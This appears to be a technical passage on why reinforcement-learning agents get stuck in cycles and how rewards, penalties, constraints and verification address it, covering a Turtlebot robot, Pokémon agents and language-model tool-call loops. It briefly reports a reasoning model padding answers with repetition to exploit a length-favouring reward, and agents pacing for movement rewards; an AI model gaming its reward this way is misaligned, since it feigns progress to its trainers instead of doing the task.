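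Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to ending the run with probability 0.01 after every step, with no costs after it ends. An agent that cycles is therefore certain to finish, after 100 steps on average, but through this artificial ending rather than by reaching the goal. Designers accept this because, as *Infinite Horizon Total Cost MDPs* explains, a discount factor keeps the total cost bounded and guarantees that the standard methods for computing values converge. Undiscounted step costs can guarantee that an optimal policy reaches the goal, but only under the two conditions above.

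### The Turtlebot's reward

Amir and colleagues trained their Turtlebot policies with a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward that combines a distance term with a step cost. At each step the robot receives

3(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) − 0.001,

where dₜ is its distance from the target after step t. It also receives 1 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision. Around any closed path the distance terms cancel, so the sum is −0.001 times the number of steps. A left turn followed by a right turn loses 0.002, and twelve turns in the same direction lose 0.012. No cycle pays, and without discounting the cost of turning forever would be infinite.

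With the discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for turning on the spot forever add up to only 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1. Ignoring the distance term and the step penalty, a risky move that ends the run immediately, at the target with probability p and in a collision otherwise, is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is better than −0.1 only if p is greater than 0.45, so a robot with a 40% chance of getting through a gap does better to turn on the spot forever. If distances are in metres and the robot gains the 5 cm of a forward step whether or not it crashes, the distance term adds 0.15 to the move's value and the threshold falls to about 0.38.

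Raising the step cost makes stalling less attractive, but raising it too far makes crashing attractive. At 0.01, endless turning would be as bad as a collision. At 0.02, endless turning would carry a total penalty of 2, and, again leaving the distance term aside, crashing at once would be better than any route to the target longer than about 110 steps.

The distance term is also flawed, because it is a plain difference without the factor γ. Suppose the target is just behind a thin wall, and the robot has to drive 2 metres along the wall, round its end, and 2 metres back. At 5 cm per step this takes 80 steps, ignoring turns. With distances in metres, the robot loses 0.15 per step on the way out and regains it on the way back, but discounting shrinks the later gains more. The trip is worth about −1.25, even with the reward for arriving. Turning on the spot forever is worth −0.1, so the optimal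 policy is to stay behind the wall and turn.

Replacing the distance term with 3(dₜ₋₁ − 0.99dₜ) makes it potential-based, with −3d as the potential. The trip round the wall is then worth about 0.40 and turning on the spot is still worth −0.1, which reverses their ranking.

On an open floor, even the original reward strongly favours driving. With the target 2 metres straight ahead, 40 forward steps are worth about 5.6, while turning forever is worth −0.1. But Amir and colleagues still found policies that turn back and forth endlessly. When the way to the target is clear, the reward can't explain this behaviour, so the policy must have learned the wrong action despite the reward.

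## Penalising cycles during training

Some of the Turtlebot's policies learned to turn back and forth, even though its reward function did not reward any cycle in place. An engineer can respond by adding a cycle penalty, which the training program subtracts from the reward when the agent repeats itself. A penalty on every step also removes the gain from cycles, but it penalises useful steps too. A cycle penalty can be much larger because it doesn't affect an agent that never repeats itself.

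### Counting visits

The simplest detector counts how often the agent has visited each state during the current episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish.

```
at the start of an episode:
    set all visit counts to 0
    visits[key(start state)] = 1

at every step:
    the policy picks action a in state s
    the environment returns next state s2 and reward r
    if s2 is a good state:
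        set all visit counts to 0
    visits[key(s2)] = visits[key(s2)] + 1
    if visits[key(s2)] > m:
        r = r - c
    train on (s, a, r, s2)
```

The function `key` determines which states count as the same. A robot almost never returns to exactly the same position, so the engineer has to round, say to the nearest 10 cm and 30°. Rounding too coarsely penalises a robot for creeping through a narrow gap, while rounding too finely misses cycles in which the robot drifts a few centimetres on each lap. Clearing the counts in good states lets a patrol robot start its next round without a penalty.

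The first m visits to a cell carry no penalty, and each later visit carries a penalty of c. In the five-cell corridor with the bonus of 1 for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2, once both cells have been visited m times, c must exceed 0.5 for a round trip between them to reduce the total reward. This is the same threshold as for the step penalty.

### When the reward depends on the past

A visit-count penalty breaks the Markov property. Suppose the corridor has no bonus, m is 1 and c is 1, and the agent moves left from cell 2. If it started in cell 0, it has already visited cell 1, so it loses 1. If it started in cell 3, cell 1 is new and it loses nothing. The same action in the same state therefore has two different rewards. A learner that stores one value for each state and action can only average them, and the average shifts whenever the starting cells or the policy change, which the usual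 convergence proofs don't cover.

The agent can also be penalised for the wrong move. If it starts in cell 2 and moves left by mistake, it receives no penalty, because cell 1 is new. When it moves right to correct this, it is penalised for returning to cell 2. The learner has to work out from later rewards that the move left caused the penalty.

Adding the visit counts to the state makes the reward depend only on the current state and action again, but it also makes the state space much larger. Even if the state records only whether the agent has visited each cell, the corridor has up to 80 states and a 10 × 10 grid has about 6 × 10³¹.

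An agent that can see the counts may also behave differently. In the corridor with the bonus, suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 5, γ = 0.9, m = 3 and c = 1. The best policy for this agent, starting from cell 1, is to go back from cell 2 twice, collecting the bonus three times and using up its free visits, and then leave for the goal. Its return is 5.12, against 5.05 for going straight there. A deterministic agent that can't see the counts must either go straight to the goal or go back and forth forever, which is worth −0.64 with the penalty, so it goes straight. The penalty removes the endless cycle for both agents.

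### Penalties in grid worlds and in Pokémon

*Cyclophobic Reinforcement Learning* (Wagner, Arndt et al., 2023) penalises cycles to make an agent explore. When the agent repeats a state-action pair from earlier in the episode, the pair just before the repeat receives a penalty of 1, and another 1 each time this happens again. Wagner et al. acknowledge that the penalty depends on the history of the episode. The agent learns with SARSA, which updates the value of each action from its reward and the value of the action the agent takes next, so the penalty gradually spreads back to the moves that led into the cycle.

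The agent also learns from five cropped views of its surroundings, from 9 × 9 cells down to 2 × 1. For example, four left turns bring it back to where it began. In a large view, it would have to learn this separately in every place. In the smallest view, many places look alike, so the agent can apply what it learns in one place to others.

Wagner and colleagues tested the method in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds with keys and doors where the agent earns a reward only at the end. Without earlier training on other worlds, it learned much faster in three of six environments than competitors such as C-BET and NovelD, which reward the agent for finding something new. In the other three, it struggled because it stores values in a table and treats a red key and a blue key as unrelated. In a separate test of 10,000 steps, the agent found the goal with the penalty alone, without the smaller views.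 Agents that explored at random, earned a bonus for rare states or started with optimistic values did not find it. The researchers compared rewards and the areas agents visited, so these results are about exploration and don't show how often the finished policies cycle.

*PokeRL* applies penalties to a neural network that plays the opening of Pokémon Red from the screen. Its early agents paced between two tiles to collect small movement rewards. The system now penalises three kinds of repetition:

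- visiting a tile more than three times, with a larger penalty after five visits;
- repeating a pattern within the last 20 actions, such as alternating two buttons;
- returning repeatedly to within a small radius of an earlier position.

To measure the effect, *PokeRL* counts a "loop episode" whenever the agent visits one tile more than ten times or triggers the pattern detector more than 20 times. Loop episodes fell from 41.2% of 1,000 episodes before the change to 4.7% of 1,000 after it. The penalties target almost the same events as this measure, so some fall was likely. Task success would be a more independent test, but *PokeRL* reports it only for the finished system, which leaves the house in about 65% of episodes and reaches the tall grass in about 60%.

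Some of these penalties compensate for rewards that encourage cycling. The agent receives 0.2 times the distance it moves, so if the program measures distance from step to step, moving to a neighbouring tile and back earns 0.4. The agent also receives a tiny bonus when its recent actions include at least four different ones, and it can get this by walking up, left, down and right, which returns it to its starting tile. Auditing the reward first would reduce the need for penalties.

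*PokeRL* also gives the network some of the history it needs, as an image that marks the tiles the agent has visited. In a comparison over 300,000 steps, this raised the share of the town the agent explored from 12% to 41%. The image only partly restores the Markov property, because it doesn't distinguish a tile visited once from one visited three times, for which the next visit brings a penalty.

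One of the cycles, in Pokémon Red, came from the game's controls rather than the reward, so no penalty could have fixed it. The first press of a direction button turns the character and only the second moves it. Early agents pressed once per action and spun on the spot. The developers fixed this by making each action press the button twice.

### Agents that repeat a tool call

A language-model agent acts by writing text, including calls to tools such as search, and reads the results. *DeLoop* studies Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. When the agent had its full history available, it repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of tasks. When a program replaced older history with a summary to save space, the share rose to 57.3%.

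In an experiment with 300 decision points, the agent repeated its latest call 3.3% of the time when it could see the record of that call and its result, and 48.8% of the time when the record was removed. But the record isn't enough to prevent repetition over a whole task, as the 29.0% with full history shows.

*DeLoop* turns each loop into a training example. Given the history just before the repeated call, it treats that call as the wrong action and the agent's first later action that breaks the loop as the right one. Direct preference optimisation, a method for learning from such pairs, then makes the right action more likely relative to the wrong one. The researchers also tried ordinary penalties with GRPO, which samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

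| Training | Tasks with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| GRPO, one loop reward per episode | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
| GRPO, penalty on each repeated call | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Preference pairs, higher learning rate | 0.7% | 19.3% | 1.6 |

A penalty on each repeated call worked far better than a single reward for the whole episode, which doesn't identify the call at fault. Training on the pairs worked even better, perhaps because they also supply an alternative action. When the researchers replaced the right action in each pair with a random one from the same history, 41.9% of tasks still had a loop.

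Shorter runs leave less time for loops, which could explain part of the improvement. *DeLoop* therefore compares runs over the same steps, 5 to 9, where the share of repeated calls fell from 22.3% to 4.1%. Near-duplicate calls also fell, from 34.3% to 19.0% of actions, so the agent didn't switch to slightly altered repeats. On the larger Qwen3-32B, loops fell from 38.5% to 12.9% of tasks and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Results were weaker on ScienceWorld, where a version trained on more varied tasks still looped in 83.5% of tasks, down from 96.5%, and its success fell from 3.5% to 1.5%.

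A program that blocks repeated calls prevents the loop but doesn't change the policy. With such a blocker, the untrained agent tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without one.

*DeLoop* also proves a limit on what training can achieve when the agent can't tell a repeat from a new action. Let δ be the lowest probability, given what the agent sees, that an action it takes is a repeat. An agent that averages at most ε repeats per task can then average at most ε/δ actions per task. With δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, that is half an action. Such an agent can avoid loops only by doing almost nothing, so it needs better information about its past as well as a penalty.

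### Repetition in written reasoning

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can also get stuck repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that looping had become less severe as language models grew and their training data improved, but became severe again with reasoning models. It suggests that the cause may be their training texts, which contain a lot of backtracking and reflection.

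Reinforcement learning can make this worse if longer answers receive more reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes a model that padded its answers to hard questions with repetition instead of learning to solve them. The researchers then penalised repeated n-grams, which are sequences of n words or word fragments. The model trained with this penalty wrote shorter answers and did better on the tests. As with the tool calls, the penalty worked best when it applied to the repeated words rather than to the whole answer.

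Other teams use different formulas. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a medical reasoning model, penalises repeated three-word sequences only above a threshold, as with the free visits in the pseudocode. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) multiplies the reward for the answer by 0.1 when the text is repetitive, so if wrong answers get zero reward, repetition in them is not penalised. *ARCHER* (2026) penalises length T beyond a limit T_max in proportion to (T − T_max)/T_max, so a loop that ends before the limit is not penalised.

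A separate penalty isn't always necessary. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on the format and length of its answers repeated itself a lot at first, mostly through formatting errors, but much less after 15 training steps. N-gram penalties probably miss some loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) finds that reasoning models can repeat the same ideas in different words, which methods designed for repeated word sequences don't catch.

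### Too small or too large

If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts it and keeps repeating itself. Its reward rises during training, but the number of repeats levels off well above zero. If the penalty is too large, repeats disappear but so does useful activity. In the last row of the *DeLoop* table, for example, loops occur in under 1% of tasks, but the agent takes only 1.6 steps per task and its success rate is almost six points lower than before training. In *PokeRL*, large penalties made training collapse, and the developers had to reduce them about tenfold.

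In *HAPO* (2025), a correct answer received a reward of 1, and the penalty was the share of the text in repeated three-token sequences, so a correct but highly repetitive answer could lose almost all of its reward. Answers became shorter, but accuracy fell by about 5, 8 and 9% on three sets of mathematics problems. The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong. They also suggest penalising longer repeated sequences instead, which might identify padding better because mathematical writing repeats short phrases for good reasons.

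The combined reward hides these failures, because it can rise when the agent gives up on the task to avoid penalties. The engineer should plot success, repeats and episode length separately.

The right penalty size can also change during training. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, the reward favoured long answers more strongly when the model was often wrong, so preventing repetition at that stage required a stronger penalty.

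### Learning the size of the penalty

Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty automatically. The engineer chooses a limit d on the average number of violations per episode, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within it. Let J_R be the average total reward and J_C the average number of violations. The standard method maximises

J_R − λ(J_C − d),

where λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, does the work of the penalty c. At regular intervals, the program also updates λ to

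max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a small learning rate. The penalty therefore grows while the agent breaks the limit and shrinks when it has room to spare. With d = 1 and η = 0.01, an agent with 13 violations per episode raises λ by 0.12 at each update. Once it is down to 0.5 violations, λ falls by 0.005 per update.

A limit is easier to choose than a penalty because it describes behaviour directly, but it applies only to the average. Suppose one episode in a thousand gets stuck and collects 100 violations before timing out, while the others have none. The average is 0.1, which satisfies a limit of 1. A limit of zero would rule this out, but then J_C − d is never negative, so the penalty weight λ never falls and may grow until the agent neglects the task.

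In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) took this approach further and trained a robot without any reward. The robot, which has six telescopic legs, had to stand up from arbitrary poses without falling, hitting the floor with its body or swinging its legs too fast. The program learned a multiplier for each requirement. The robot reached the upright pose in simulation and in reality, while policies trained with five hand-written reward functions failed to reach it in simulation, though Ishihara and colleagues don't claim that no reward function could work. They weren't trying to prevent cycles, but their study shows that learned multipliers can balance many requirements at once. Their policy also receives the time step and its own last few outputs, the kind of history that a rule against repetition needs.

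### The Turtlebot with three rules

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of learned penalties against cycling. The test used the Turtlebot with the reward described earlier. The network has nine inputs (seven distance readings and the target's distance and direction) and selects one of three actions, which are moving forward, turning left and turning right.

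The researchers wrote three rules as scenarios, which are small programs that run side by side, watch the robot's actions and block some of them:

- after a turn, don't turn the other way before moving forward;
- don't make more than seven 30° turns in a row in the same direction;
- don't turn when the target is straight ahead and the path is clear.

During training, "block" only means that the action counts as a violation of a rule. The robot still carries out the action, and the program adds 1 to that rule's cost. Turning left, right, left and right without moving forward adds 3 to the cost of the back-and-forth rule.

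This rule depends on the turns the robot has made since it last moved forward, which aren't among the network's nine inputs. A right turn in a given spot incurs a penalty of 1 after a left turn and none after a forward move, but the inputs are the same in both cases. The network can still avoid the penalty by choosing the same direction in neighbouring headings. Restoring the Markov property for this rule would take two extra inputs, one for whether the robot has turned left since its last forward move and one for whether it has turned right. The last action alone isn't enough, because a right turn that follows another right turn is penalised only if the robot has also turned left since it last moved forward. For the second rule, the network would need the direction and number of consecutive turns.

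Corsi and colleagues trained the policies with PPO, a common method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Combined with ordinary Lagrange multipliers, PPO reduced violations but didn't reach a high success rate, because the penalties can grow quickly early on and take over the training. The researchers made three main changes:

- The multipliers start at zero and change only while the agent has succeeded in more than 60% of its last 100 episodes, so it learns to reach the target first.
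- They learn at a tenth of the policy's rate.
- The program rescales them so that together they never outweigh the reward. If λ̃ₖ is the unscaled multiplier of rule k, the penalty weight is λₖ = λ̃ₖ / (2 Σ λ̃), where Σ λ̃ is the sum over all rules, and the reward has the weight 1 − Σ λₖ.

The text describes one half as an upper limit for the sum of the penalty weights, but the printed formula makes the sum exactly one half as soon as any multiplier is positive. If the formula is taken literally, the penalty for a single rule would then always have the same weight as the reward, which is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 1 per violation. With three rules, the formula still adjusts how that half is divided among the penalties.

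Averaged over more than 100 training runs, the success rate settled at about 87% without rules. With the back-and-forth rule, it was about 95%, and violations of that rule fell from about 13 per episode to almost none. With all three rules, success was again about 95%, and the three penalised behaviours, which had occurred about 13, 3 and 17 times per episode without rules, almost disappeared. Some individual agents trained with the original reward also reached about 95% success, so the rules may have made good results more common without improving the best ones.

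The comparison with fixed penalties is less clear. An earlier method by Yerushalmi and colleagues subtracts a fixed amount for each violation, which the engineer may have to adjust whenever a rule is added. Corsi and colleagues report fewer violations with their method, but they set the fixed penalty to 1.0 when they compared success rates and to 0.05 when they compared violations. At 1.0, the penalty for one wrong turn equals the penalty for a collision. At 0.05, the penalties for 13 wrong turns add up to 0.65, less than the reward of 1 for arriving. The experiment doesn't show how a penalty between these values would have performed on both measures.

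### What a verifier found in the trained policies

Near-zero violations in training don't rule out violations in states the robot rarely meets. Corsi and colleagues therefore ran a verifier on 60 policies trained without the rules and 60 trained with all three, allowing up to 36 hours for each query. Every policy had a success rate of at least 85%.

| Rule | Training | Violation found | Proved to comply | No answer |
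|---|---|---|---|---|
| No back-and-forth turns | Without rules | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 22 | 38 | 0 |
| No more than seven turns in a row | Without rules | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| | With rules | 0 | 41 | 19 |
| No turning when the path is clear | Without rules | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| | With rules | 9 | 34 | 17 |

Training with the rules made a large difference. Turning back and forth almost vanished from the training episodes, but 22 of the 60 policies could still do it. The penalty acts only on behaviour in those episodes, while the verifier also checks inputs that never came up in them.

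A single violation of the back-and-forth rule consists of only two turns. The robot repeats them endlessly if the second turn restores exactly the same observation and the policy always responds to that observation in the same way. A passing person, a slightly inaccurate turn or some randomness in the policy may break the cycle. Eight turns in the same direction violate the second rule, but they rotate the robot through only two thirds of a full circle, and it may then drive on.

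The first two rules together prevent all endless cycles in place, whether back and forth or all the way round, if the policy is deterministic, the turns are exact and the obstacles don't move. Verification proved that 38 of the 60 policies trained with the rules obey the first and 41 obey the second, so at least 19 obey both and can't cycle in place under these conditions. It proved neither rule for any of the 60 policies trained without them.

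## What convergence of training guarantees

Back-and-forth turning almost vanished from the Turtlebot's training episodes, but some of its policies still produced it. Engineers usually say that training has converged when the learning curve, a plot of average reward against training time, levels off. A flat curve shows only that the average reward over the training episodes has stopped changing. Convergence can also mean something stronger, that the estimated values approach the true ones or that the action the policy chooses in each state stops changing. This stronger convergence can rule out cycles, but only under conditions that neural networks rarely meet.

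### What Q-learning converges to

Q-learning, the method that DQN extends to neural networks, keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When the agent takes a in s, receives the reward r and arrives in s′, the program changes the entry to

Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.

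*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives Q-learning as an example of an algorithm that converges in the limit. With discounted rewards, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. This requires a finite table and step sizes α that shrink at a suitable rate. The step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that an entry can recover from any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that random fluctuations average out. Setting α to 1/n at the nth update of an entry meets both conditions on the sums. The standard proofs also assume that training visits every pair of state and action infinitely often, as Ameloot and Van den Bussche note in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning* (2015).

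In the five-cell corridor, suppose every run starts in cell 3 and the agent always moves right from there. The entries for cell 2 then never change again, however wrong they are. Random actions can lead to corrections, but slowly. If the agent picks a random direction one time in ten and otherwise moves right, it enters cell 2 in one run in 20 and cell 0 in about one run in 7,200.

Even perfect convergence doesn't remove a cycle that the reward makes optimal, such as the one in the corridor with the bonus for stepping from cell 1 to cell 2.

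If the reward is correct, the greedy policy becomes optimal once every error is less than half the smallest gap between the best action in a state and the next best. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the smallest gap in the corridor is about 0.0097, between moving right from cell 0 and pushing against the wall, so errors below about 0.0049 are small enough. The theorem guarantees that the errors will eventually become this small, but not by any particular time.

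### Why the proof doesn't cover neural networks

A robot with a camera may never receive the same image twice, so it can't visit every state even once, and its network has to generalise. The same weights determine the values of all states, so an update in one state also changes the estimates in others. But the convergence proof for tables relies on each update changing a single entry.

Sharing weights between states can make the value estimates diverge. In one simple task, state A leads to state B, B ends the run, and nothing earns a reward, so both true values are 0. A network with a single weight w estimates the value of A as w and B as 2w. With γ = 0.99, a step from A to B gives A a target of 1.98w. If w is positive, the update raises it, which also raises the next target. With α = 0.1, w grows by 9.8% per update, or more than 10,000-fold in 100 updates. If training updated B equally often,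 w would shrink to zero instead. So whether the estimates converge depends on which states the agent visits.

PPO, the algorithm used to train the Turtlebot policies, adjusts the policy directly to raise the average reward. It may settle on a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, but that policy can still contain a cycle. If one episode in 10,000 reaches the cycle and escaping it adds 1 to that episode's reward, removing the cycle raises the average reward by only 0.0001. Further training can also introduce a cycle into a policy that had none.

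### How accurate the values must be

An engineer can do without a convergence proof if the learned values are accurate enough. Consider a deterministic, undiscounted task in which the agent can reach the goal from every state and each step costs at least c. Let J(s) be the true cost-to-go, the lowest total cost of getting from s to the goal, and let Ĵ(s) be the network's estimate. Suppose the two never differ by more than e.

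The greedy policy chooses the step with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated cost-to-go. Say that this step costs k and leads to s′, while the truly best step costs k* and leads to s*. Since the policy preferred s′,

k + Ĵ(s′) ≤ k* + Ĵ(s*).

Replacing the estimates with the true values changes each side by at most e, so

k + J(s′) ≤ k* + J(s*) + 2e = J(s) + 2e.

Because k is at least c, it follows that

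J(s′) ≤ J(s) − (c − 2e).

If e is less than c/2, the true cost-to-go falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches the goal, so it is a ranking function. The agent can't return to an earlier state, because the cost-to-go there is higher.

The inequality also limits the route to J(s)/(c − 2e) steps. If every step costs exactly c and the errors are at most c/4, the agent needs at most twice as many steps as the shortest route. The c/2 condition also works for networks that estimate the cost of each action instead of each state. If the transitions are random, the expected cost-to-go falls by at least c − 2e per step, so the agent still arrives with probability 1 and the same formula limits its average number of steps.

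In the corridor with a cost of 1 per step, the true cost-to-go is 3 from cell 1 and 1 from cell 3. If the network estimates these as 1.9 and 2.1, moving left from cell 2 seems to cost 2.9 in total and moving right 3.1, so the agent moves left. If the other estimates are correct, it then moves back to cell 2 and repeats the cycle forever.

Both errors in this example are 1.1, well above c/2 = 0.5. At cell 2, the agent still chooses the correct step with errors of just under 1, because the wrong step leaves it two cells further from the goal than the correct one. The limit is lower at cell 0, where moving left leaves the agent in place, only one cell further from the goal than moving right. If the network estimates cell 0 at 3.49 instead of 4 and cell 1 at 3.51 instead of 3, the agent pushes against the wall forever. Errors of 0.51 can therefore cause a cycle, so no general condition can be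 much looser than c/2.

For a step cost of 0.001, as in the Turtlebot's reward, the errors must stay below 0.0005, which is 1/2,000 of the reward for reaching the target. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 wouldn't help, because the errors would grow by the same factor. Discounting makes the requirement stricter, because it shrinks the differences in value between states far from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and only step costs counted, the limit falls to about 0.00018 at 100 steps from the goal and about 0.000003 at 500 steps.

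The training program's error figures don't show whether the network meets this limit, because they are averages and the limit applies to every state. If one state in a million has an error of 0.1 and the rest are exact, the root-mean-square error is only 0.0001.

The program also doesn't know the true values J, but it can measure the Bellman error, which is the difference between Ĵ(s) and the lowest value of k + Ĵ(s′) over the available steps. If this error is less than c in every state, the estimate falls at every greedy step, and the agent can't cycle. An engineer can check this condition without knowing J, but a training program computes the error only for the states it samples.

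### Learning from revisits

Ameloot and Van den Bussche study an agent that doesn't estimate values. It stores one action for each state and remembers which states it has visited in the current trial, which ends when the agent earns a reward. Whenever it returns to a state in the same trial, it draws a new action for that state at random and stores it.

```
at the start of a trial:
    forget all visited states

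at every step, in state q:
    if the agent has already visited q in this trial:
        policy[q] = an action drawn at random
    mark q as visited
    take policy[q]
    if this earns the reward, end the trial
```

In the corridor with the wrong arrow in cell 2, an agent that starts in cell 0 visits cells 0, 1, 2 and then 1 again. It draws a new action for cell 1, although the old one was correct. Eventually it returns to cell 2 and draws "right", which takes it to cell 3 and then to the goal.

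In a deterministic task, one successful trial from each starting state is enough to rule out cycles. When a trial ends, the policy stores, for each visited state, the action the agent took when it last left that state. Following these actions always leads to a state that the agent last left later in the trial, so the route can't revisit a state. In a later trial from a different starting state, the agent either finds a new route to the goal or joins one that already works.

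Learning is harder when an action can have several outcomes. Ameloot and Van den Bussche therefore define a class of tasks, which they call reducible, in which the agent can make progress whatever the outcome. They sort the states into layers:

- The first layer contains the goal states.
- Each further layer adds every state with an action whose possible successors all lie in the previous layer.

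The task is reducible if the layers eventually include every state.

Their example has three states, and the goal is state 3.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 3 |

The first layer is {3}. The second adds state 2, because action b always leads from 2 to 3, and the third adds state 1, because b always leads from 1 to 2. The task is therefore reducible, and an agent that always takes b reaches the goal without repeating a state.

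Suppose the agent starts every trial in state 1 and has stored action *a* for both states. In the first trial, *a* leaves it in state 1, so it draws a new action. It draws *b*, moves to state 2, and reaches the goal with *a*. It has stored *b* for state 1 and *a* for state 2. In the second trial, *b* takes it to state 2 and *a* takes it back to state 1. It draws *a*, which happens to lead to the goal, so it has again stored *a* for both states. If these two trials repeat forever by chance, the policy never settles.

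A fairness assumption excludes this sort of bad luck. It requires that if the same situation (the same current state, stored actions and visited states) recurs infinitely often, then every action the agent may draw there, and every possible outcome, also occurs infinitely often. In the example, the agent must eventually draw b when it returns to state 1 in the second trial. This takes it back to state 2, where it must eventually draw b too. It then reaches the goal with b stored for both states and never changes its policy again. If fair coins decide every draw and every outcome, this takes nine trials on average.

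The main theorem is that, under this assumption, the algorithm converges on every reducible task. Every trial ends with a reward, and after some point the policy stops changing and no trial contains a cycle.

The proof works outwards from the goal. If a trial never ended, some states would recur infinitely often. A goal state can't be one of them, because the agent would eventually draw an action that earns the reward. A state in the second layer can't either, because the agent would draw that state's good action infinitely often and so visit goal states infinitely often. The same reasoning rules out every further layer, and a similar argument shows that the stored actions eventually stop changing.

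The theorem does not guarantee a short route or quick learning. Suppose 20 states lie in a chain before the goal, and each has one action that advances the agent and one that sends it back to the start. If the stored actions are random at first, the agent needs 20 correct choices in a row, which takes about two million steps on average in the first trial. In simulations by Ameloot and Van den Bussche, the number of trials before convergence grew almost linearly with the length of a grid corridor, but faster than linearly with the length of chains in which a wrong action sent the agent back to the start.

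Many ordinary tasks aren't reducible. In the slippery corridor, every move may leave the agent where it is, so no cell outside the goal ever joins a layer. The algorithm treats each slip as a revisit and draws a new action, even if the old action was already to move right, so its policy never stops changing.

The algorithm also requires a finite number of states that the agent can tell apart. In continuous space, the engineer would have to round the robot's position, as for the visit-count penalty. A 5 cm step can then leave the robot in the same 10 cm cell, just as a slip can.

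Ameloot and Van den Bussche also give an exact test for whether the policy is final. The policy is final if and only if it is certain to earn the reward from every state it can reach from the starting states. The test uses every possible outcome of every stored action, so it requires a model of the task as well as the agent's experience.

### An exit that may not exist

Without such a model, the agent has only a finite number of samples. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) asked which temporal-logic requirements an agent can then learn to meet with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. The designer chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's chance of meeting the requirement must be within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on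 ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

A requirement is PAC-learnable if an algorithm can find a near-optimal policy for it, with high probability, from a number of samples that can be bounded without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that this is possible if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which it is always clear whether a run meets the requirement. "Reach the goal within four steps of the start" is therefore learnable, but "eventually reach the goal" and □◇G ("visit G infinitely often") are not. "Make progress within every N steps" isn't learnable either if the task never ends, because a violation could still come later. In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues proved that no such guarantee is possible for safety requirements or for reaching a goal.

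Suppose a robot is in a closed room with two buttons. Each press of one button opens the exit with probability p, and each press of the other permanently locks the room with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The best policy is to keep pressing the button that opens the exit, which succeeds with probability 1 for any p > 0 if there is no deadline. But until the robot has seen a press have an effect, it can only guess which button is which.

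Yang and colleagues show that the robot needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For a 90% chance of learning a near-optimal policy, that is 161 samples if p is 0.01 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no fixed number of samples is guaranteed to be enough. In their experiments with existing algorithms on this problem, the number of samples needed also rose steeply as p fell.

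A deadline makes the problem learnable because very small probabilities no longer matter. If the robot has 1,000 presses and p is one in a million, even the right button opens the exit in only 0.1% of runs, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

The proof by Alur and colleagues compares environments in which a transition has probability zero with others in which it is very unlikely. Undesired cycles create a similar uncertainty. Suppose an engineer watches a robot alternate between two states for 10,000 steps. If the cycle has no exit, the robot will never reach its goal. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of leading out of the cycle to the goal, the robot will get there with probability 1, after a million steps on average. But even in this second case, the engineer has a 99% chance of seeing no exit in 10,000 steps. So although the theorems are about learning a policy,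 samples alone can't establish whether a fixed policy satisfies □◇G either.

Successful tests also can't rule out undesired cycles. If a patrol robot completes 1,000 independent rounds without getting stuck, the engineer can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 0.3% per round. But if the risk stays at 0.1% per round, the robot will eventually get stuck with probability 1.

Knowing more about the environment can help. An engineer who knows that all transitions are deterministic needs only one sample of each state-action pair. Yang and colleagues cite an algorithm that offers a guarantee if the engineer can state the smallest transition probability in the environment. For example, if every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01, an engineer who never sees a given transition in 459 tries can rule it out with 99% confidence. They also mention an algorithm that reports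 the best margin ε it can guarantee after a given time, although this margin may be 1, which guarantees nothing.

Another option is to replace the requirement with a discounted reward, for which PAC guarantees exist. But Alur and colleagues prove that, for any fixed discounted reward, the optimal policy may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. Suppose one action reaches the goal immediately with probability 0.9 and otherwise traps the agent forever. A second action can be repeated safely and reaches the goal with probability 0.01 per attempt. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the first is worth 0.9 and the second about 0.50, although the second is certain to succeed eventually. Fully converged Q-learning would therefore choose the first action, despite the 10% risk of trapping the agent. Raising γ to 0.999 gives the second action the higher value, but not if its chance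 of success is only 0.001 per attempt.

### Rewarding the cycles a task requires

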